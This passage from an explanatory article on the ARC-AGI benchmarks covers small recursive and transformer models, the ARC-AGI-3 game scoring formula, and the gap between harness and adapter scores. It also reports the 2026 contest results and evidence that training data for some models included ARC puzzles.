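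The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplifies HRM to one small network. It keeps a draft answer and a working memory. In each step, it updates the working memory several times, using the question and the current draft, and then writes a new draft. It takes up to 16 of these steps. TRM scored 45% on the original set and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won the 2025 contest's best paper prize.

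TRM officially has 7 million parameters. mvakde calls that figure misleading because training also adjusts more than 100 million parameters in a table that holds a separate code for each puzzle. mvakde thinks this makes TRM more like a lookup table and leaves the reason for its good results unclear.

To test whether the repeated revision was necessary, mvakde trained an ordinary small transformer, with no looping, on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 44% on the public test puzzles, matching TRM. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming GPU and cost 67 cents. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

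Like TRM, mvakde's model trains on the example pairs of all the test puzzles at once, though never on the answers. A person would normally meet the puzzles one at a time. When mvakde trained a separate model on each puzzle, the score fell to 20%, so more than half of the original score seems to come from what the model learned from other puzzles. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, also scores 20%. It trains a new network with 76,000 parameters on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's examples.

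These models also need copies of the puzzles with the colours swapped or the grids rotated and reflected. A grid has eight orientations, and the nine colours other than black can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so one puzzle can yield up to 2.9 million versions. The copies add no new rules, but they teach the model that rules rarely depend on direction or on a particular colour, which is prior knowledge from the developer. mvakde used such copies but would like to do without them.

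The contest limits also reduce these models' scores. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, a 2025 paper by Ronan McGovern, describes a TRM that scored 10% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. After he trained it further on the hidden puzzles within Kaggle's limits, it scored 6.67%.

Most commercial models in these tests read the grids as text. In a row-by-row list of numbers, two cells that touch vertically can be 30 positions apart. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues argued in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that much of the difficulty comes from this format, since people see the puzzles as pictures. They trained a standard image-processing network from scratch, on ARC puzzles alone, to solve each puzzle by turning one image into another. It scored 60.4% on the original set, about as well as an average person.

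mvakde's results support this. When the transformer stopped receiving each cell's row and column and got only its position in the sequence, its score fell from 44% to 24%. Some of the gap between people and language models on ARC may therefore reflect missing knowledge about space and not weak reasoning. This doesn't make ARC a bad test, since Chollet meant all solvers to start with the same core knowledge, but a text-only model doesn't start with it.

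Hand-written knowledge can also replace training entirely. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by built-in detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combining it with NVARC's system raised the score to 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so the two systems apparently solve different puzzles.

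### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring formula

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small video games, which it describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as keys. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

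The score depends on the number of actions, so it measures sample efficiency directly. Each action gives the player one more observation of how the game works. For each level, the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, computes

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. If the median person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent gets 1% for the level. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. The formula printed in the ARC-AGI-3 paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow up to 132%, but the paper's text agrees with the scoring program.

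A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that finishes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it uses. An agent that finishes all five but needs twice as many actions as the median person on each gets 25%. Because a level can count for up to 115%, an agent can score 100% on a game even if it needs more actions than people do on a few levels.

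The formula doesn't count reasoning or running code as actions, so an agent can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score, much like an Atari 100k agent that trains for hours on two hours of play. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run next to its score. To save money, its testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because finishing the level would then earn at most 4%.

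ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games because it kept only games in which at least two of the ten people who tried them finished every level. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. The comparison also puts the machines at a disadvantage in one respect, because h excludes everyone who failed to finish the level.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score by a commercial model on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), ARC Prize changed the test on 14 April, replacing the second-best human result with the median, raising the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% and issuing new versions of 15 games. Scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable, but the change is far too small to explain the later scores.

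Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize used the same minimal harness for every company. It passed the model's written reply on to the next turn but discarded the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep that reasoning and condense long conversations. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

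ARC Prize now reports two scores. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for both at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
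|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With o3, higher scores had cost more. In these runs, the maximum effort setting cost the least in both columns, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. Both harnesses ran the same model on the same games, so the gap between the columns comes from how much of its earlier reasoning the model could use. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter matches the human test more closely. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike.

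With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games, but found that once a leading model works out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

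The model was still much more expensive than a person. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using the adapter, but it scored 70.3% on the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2's score there as 79% in November, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap between the two setups than GPT-6.2 Astra, scoring 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness.

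### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest had separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, the target nobody had reached in earlier years. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score there remains unclaimed.

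Such scores depended mostly on work done outside the contest. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's model from the year before. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, far more than the contest's GPUs can hold. Frieder removed some of its specialised parts and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, a kind of compression also used in Parameter Golf.

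For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently write programs to turn the input grids into the output grids, then test the programs on the examples. Another copy then reviews their solutions. In the games, the model tests guesses about the rules with short series of moves and records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Its parameters don't change during a game. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

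Tufa Labs also led the ARC-AGI-3 track at an earlier stage, on 30 June, with an entry built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better models and the ability to see images. The team's hand-built tools for the games made the model play worse.

Training on puzzles alone still produces much lower scores. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That would have won the 2025 contest by a wide margin, but it is 55 points below the 2026 winner. A model trained from scratch can still be trained on huge numbers of artificial puzzles, so even this score may not be the result of learning from little data.

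### What the systems learned before the test

Chollet's definition counts experience against a score, but his contests limit experience only during the test. A language model may already have trained on many similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a company could produce such puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles may no longer be very new to it.

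ARC Prize thinks this has happened with the first two sets of puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. Its testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC data, though it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

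mvakde takes the collapse of scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that reasoning models had learned to solve ARC puzzles and had not become better at abstract reasoning in general. The new puzzles were also harder for people, who took ten times as long, so some drop was to be expected. But a similar split appeared between grids and games in 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about Chollet's approach, which is that a test built on one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

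ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder, because its private games differ from the public ones and developers can't see them. Companies could still have trained on artificial games of the same general type between March and September 2026. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules and goal of each hidden game itself, and it used about half as many actions as the median person. Knoche asked for this kind of comparison, between an experienced person and a pre-trained model, and on these games the model learned faster. Patel's claim that machines need far more help than people with each new skill doesn't hold for rules this simple, which a player can learn in a few minutes. ARC Prize says that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence.

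The games also don't test whether a model gets better at learning with practice. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this by giving Kimi K3.1 Pro a long series of tasks and comparing it with a copy whose memory was wiped. The model that kept its memory spent 37% less than the wiped copy on ARC-AGI-2 tasks it had already met and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3 tasks it had already met, but it spent no less on new tasks.
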